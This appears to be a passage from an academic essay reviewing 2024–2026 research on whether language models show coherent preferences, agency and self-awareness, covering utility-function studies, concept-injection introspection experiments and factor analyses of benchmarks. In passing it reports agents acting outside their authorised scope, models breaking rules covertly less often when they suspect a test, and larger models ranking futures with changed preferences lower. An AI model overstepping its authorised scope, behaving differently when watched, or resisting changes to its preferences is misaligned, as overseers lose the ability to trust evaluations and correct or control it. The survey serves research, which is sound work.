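In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) argue that METR's tasks and most other tests of AI agents mix agency with intelligence. A model might manage a longer task because it persists for longer or because it makes fewer programming mistakes. The criticism is fair, because a time horizon is a good guide to what a system can get done but shows little about whether the marks of agency rise together. Boddy and Joseph propose measuring three things separately: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it can proceed without human oversight,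 and how it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They have not yet tested this proposal.

### Whether models have coherent preferences

If a model consistently prefers some outcomes to others, we might be able to explain its choices by what it is trying to bring about. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked them to choose one from each pair. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number.

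No such function can fully describe circular preferences, like those of the man with the tea, coffee and juice. If a model chose by tossing a coin, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets were circular. Larger models also chose more decisively, and a utility function predicted their choices better.

Several other marks increased with model size. Larger models tended to value a situation more highly the likelier it was to lead to something they ranked highly, though this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had changed.

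These marks rise together, mostly gradually. But Mazeika and colleagues found that models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scored higher on these marks too, so general capability could explain much of the pattern. Most of the evidence also comes from models' answers about what they would choose.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences stay the same when the task changes. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, some made with no context and others made while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had the more interesting culture. The choices differed significantly between two contexts in 37 per cent of the comparisons.

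A second experiment followed Mazeika and colleagues but used 50 outcomes instead of their 500. Changing the context left the broad order of the outcomes much the same, but it changed the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in two different regions, by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the question had much less effect.

Coherence and stability may change in opposite directions as models improve. In the country experiment, the choices of the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, differed between contexts in 33 of 60 comparisons, while those of the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, differed in 15. One explanation is that better models are better at writing what suits a Reddit post or a news article. In that case, the choices show what the model predicts such a text would contain, and are weaker evidence of any preferences of its own.

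Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first confirmed that a utility function predicted the choices of seven models, with an average accuracy of 94 per cent on choices it had not been fitted to. Then they gave each model writing and translation tasks and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. The model had ranked this outcome either high or low. Three other models judged the work without being told whether it was for a high-ranked or low-ranked outcome.

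The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the tasks left room for improvement. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work with no sponsor, which suggests that they did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

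This resembles Adams and Dickinson's devaluation experiment with rats, but here the value of the outcome made no difference, even though the same models had ranked the outcomes clearly. The models may not have taken the sponsor seriously, but then it is odd that their work got worse when the cause was harmful. Perhaps training against harmful requests affects their work in a way that their rankings of countries or animals do not.

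Other results suggest caution about what models say they prefer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their actions much better than the preferences they state. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, they should pay £10 to swap the clock for the lamp, but the models' answers were inconsistent, and no single utility function reproduced them. Because these were estimates of another person's preferences, they give little evidence about what a model itself pursues, but they show that a model can rank things sensibly and still be inconsistent about amounts.

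Coherent choice is thus a real regularity in language models. If we know that a model ranks one outcome far above another, we can predict its next answer to a similar question, but not much about how hard it will work.

### Dung's dimensions in 2026

Dung judged that a language model that only produces text lacks autonomy and efficacy. Many systems in 2026 run for hours, use a computer and keep notes on what they have done. The table applies his five dimensions to such a system.

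| Dimension | A tool-using system in 2026 | What keeps the score down |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Often reaches the higher level, since it compares options by their likely results | It sometimes takes useless detours or gathers too little information |
| Autonomy | Works for hours without another prompt, using methods nobody wrote for it | A person usually sets the task |
| Efficacy | High on a computer, where it can run programs, change files and send messages | It depends on the access people give it |
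| Planning | High, and partly learned from the results of earlier attempts | It becomes less reliable as tasks get longer |
| Intentionality | Partial, since it can criticise a plan and revise it | The preferences it states are a poor guide to what it does |

By Dung's rule, such a system is more of an agent than a model that only produces text, and probably more of one than a chess engine. But if autonomy requires starting without a prompt, the system can't be ranked against a bacterium, which swims without anyone setting it a task.

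The scores changed for different reasons. A developer can increase a model's efficacy in an afternoon by connecting it to a computer, but planning depends much more on training. Autonomy has increased mainly in how long a system can keep working, and less in whether it chooses what to do. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) similarly observes that people still specify most of these systems' goals, and that the systems are free mainly to choose sub-goals and carry out plans. That freedom can be considerable, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents acted outside their authorised scope.

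Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including representation, decision-making and learning, each of which comes in degrees. They count both a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner as agents that have these capacities to a low degree. They call the seven capacities a "functional kind" because a system that has them can coordinate them to pursue a goal across time and changing circumstances. Their account gives a reason to expect the capacities to support each other. For example, a system can't work out the expected value of an action without representing its situation and having some goal. But Chai and Railton don't measure how strongly the capacities support each other in language models.

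Barandiaran and Almendros would not accept the new scores as evidence of autonomous agency. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful conversations without having its own purposes. Giving ChatGPT a web browser would not change this, because its standards would still come from outside. They disagree with Dung about which features count toward agency, and measuring task length could not settle that disagreement.

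### What models can report about themselves

Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. They asked 16 models more than 13,000 questions that tested, for example, whether a model could identify what it was and tell a test from real use. All the models did better than chance, but even the best fell well short of the human baseline on some tasks. A model's general knowledge only partly predicted its score. Models trained as chat assistants outscored the versions without that training on this dataset, but not on tests of general knowledge.

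A model can answer many questions about itself by repeating what its developers taught it. Felix Binder and colleagues tried to rule this out in 2024 by training a model to predict its own behaviour, such as whether its answer to a given question would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the first model's answers to make the same predictions. The first model still predicted itself better, which suggests that it had information the second model lacked. This result held only on simple tasks.

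*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model can detect a change to its internal state. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey records the model's activations when it is asked to talk about dust and subtracts the average activations for other words. He then adds this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detects an injected thought. To succeed, the model must report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then name the right concept.

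Lindsey tested nine Claude models. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time, but it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. It reported injections before writing anything that would reveal them, so it could not have inferred them from its own words. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they had not just made it more agreeable. Lindsey warns that the model may still invent details, such as how an injected thought feels.

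In another of his experiments, he put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he had injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, it tended to say it had meant the word. The model was apparently using some trace of what it had been about to say, not just judging whether the word made sense.

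These abilities depended on more than one process. In Opus 4 and 4.1, two of them worked best when Lindsey injected the concept about two-thirds of the way through the network, but recognising an unintended word depended most on an earlier point. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best overall, but among the other models, general capability was not strongly linked to detecting injected thoughts. Models at every capability level could think about a word on instruction while writing an unrelated sentence.

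*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) follows this up in models whose workings outside researchers can inspect. One of them, OLMo-3.1-32B, comes with saved copies from several stages of training. After learning to predict text and imitate good answers, the model reported injected thoughts more often when there were none than when there were. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, it detected real injections about 10 percentage points more often than it raised false alarms.

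This is the closest these studies come to finding a threshold, but two saved copies aren't enough to tell whether the ability appeared suddenly between them or grew gradually. The ability also didn't depend on training about the self. Training on comparisons from any one of the subjects tried could produce it, so it seems to be a by-product of learning to tell better answers from worse ones.

The same experiments show how much a crossing point can depend on the test. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, removing the tendency to refuse requests raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Training had apparently taught the model to deny having thoughts, which hid an ability it already had. Detecting a thought and naming it relied on largely different mechanisms, and naming happened later in the network.

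Awareness of being tested is a separate ability. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models increasingly mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. They also found evidence that this affected the models' behaviour. A model was less likely to break rules covertly when its reasoning treated the situation as a test. Models may recognise a test without writing that they have, so their written reasoning gives only a minimum estimate of how often they do.

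### Whether the forms of self-awareness agree

The evidence points to several abilities. A model can know that it is a language model without any access to its own workings, because its developers trained it to say so. Lindsey gives this as an example of a report that is accurate but not grounded in the state it describes. The case of the patient K.C. is roughly similar, since he still knew his own character despite his amnesia.

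Self-knowledge and introspection both improve during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But that training can also improve one while weakening the other. For example, teaching a model to say that it is an AI without thoughts may improve its answers about what it is, but make it less likely to report a thought that someone has injected.

Recognising a test might not require either of these. A model might notice that a company's emails look invented, as a human reader would, without consulting its own state. Its behaviour would change only if it then concluded that it was itself being tested. So we can't infer that a model that recognises tests will also notice changes in its own activations, or vice versa. The comparison remains indirect because the studies ran the three kinds of test on different models.

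### What general ability explains

Researchers have looked for a few abilities behind models' many test scores. They use factor analysis, which finds groups of scores that tend to rise and fall together. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The scores tended to correlate positively, and a general factor explained much of the pattern.

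None of those tests measured agency as such. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto came closer in 2024, when they summarised the scores of about 100 models using a few general dimensions. They could accurately predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do on tasks that required them to act, based on their scores on ordinary tests. Some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly also followed smooth curves. This suggests that much of what makes a model a better agent, as measured by such tasks, is what makes it better in general.

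But general capability doesn't account for all the variation among models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in 2025 that the next main difference was between models that were good at agent tasks and models that were better at mathematics and images. It called this difference "Claudiness", after the Claude models, which showed it most strongly. A company's training priorities could explain the difference, so it needn't reflect a natural grouping of abilities.

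None of these studies measures how marks of agency correlate with marks of self-awareness after controlling for general capability. Controlling for capability could change the correlation substantially. Suppose planning and introspection correlate at 0.70 across a large sample of models, and each correlates at 0.80 with general capability. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.64 between them, and the correlation remaining after controlling for it would be (0.70 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.17.

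The finding about awareness of tests is the best evidence so far that a form of self-awareness affects how a model acts. But the effect was found within particular models, so it doesn't show that models with more self-awareness generally plan better or persist longer.

### How the predictions have fared

The marks of agency have not so far emerged all at once, as we would expect if agency had a discrete essence. Time horizons lengthened over several years, preferences became coherent gradually, and models with coherent preferences still don't work harder for what they prefer. An essentialist could reply that no existing system has the essence, and nothing measured so far would refute this. For self-awareness, the best candidate for such an essence is the ability to detect injected thoughts. It was absent at one stage of training and present at the next, but the other forms of self-awareness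 did not appear with it.

A graded essence fits the results of Everitt and colleagues well, since the models ranked in much the same order on different tasks. It fits the results about preferences less well. If one underlying quantity produced both coherent choices and effort, a model with highly coherent choices should have shown at least some effort.

At present, agency best matches a cluster of properties that weakly support one another. Several marks of agency tend to occur together and increase smoothly, but any one of them can be missing, which such a cluster allows. Shared training and general capability would produce much the same pattern, though, and only Everitt and colleagues seriously tried to separate goal-directedness from ability.

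There is little sign of a cluster whose marks strongly support one another. The marks have not risen sharply at the same time, and none of these studies reduced the relevant training to see whether the marks would persist. METR's doubling times have shortened since 2024, but more computing power or better training methods could explain this faster growth without any feedback between the marks.

The idea that the marks are independent fits the evidence better for self-awareness than for agency. A model's abilities to know what it is, detect an injected thought, name that thought and recognise a test are partly independent. Some of them improve in the same period of training, but having one is weak evidence of having another.

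Finally, if the categories depend on people's purposes, the threshold for belonging to one should vary with the purpose, and in some cases it already does. A company that wants hours of programming done without supervision can reasonably call its system an agent now, but someone who wants to know whether the same system will work harder for an outcome it ranks highly doesn't yet have a reason to call it one.
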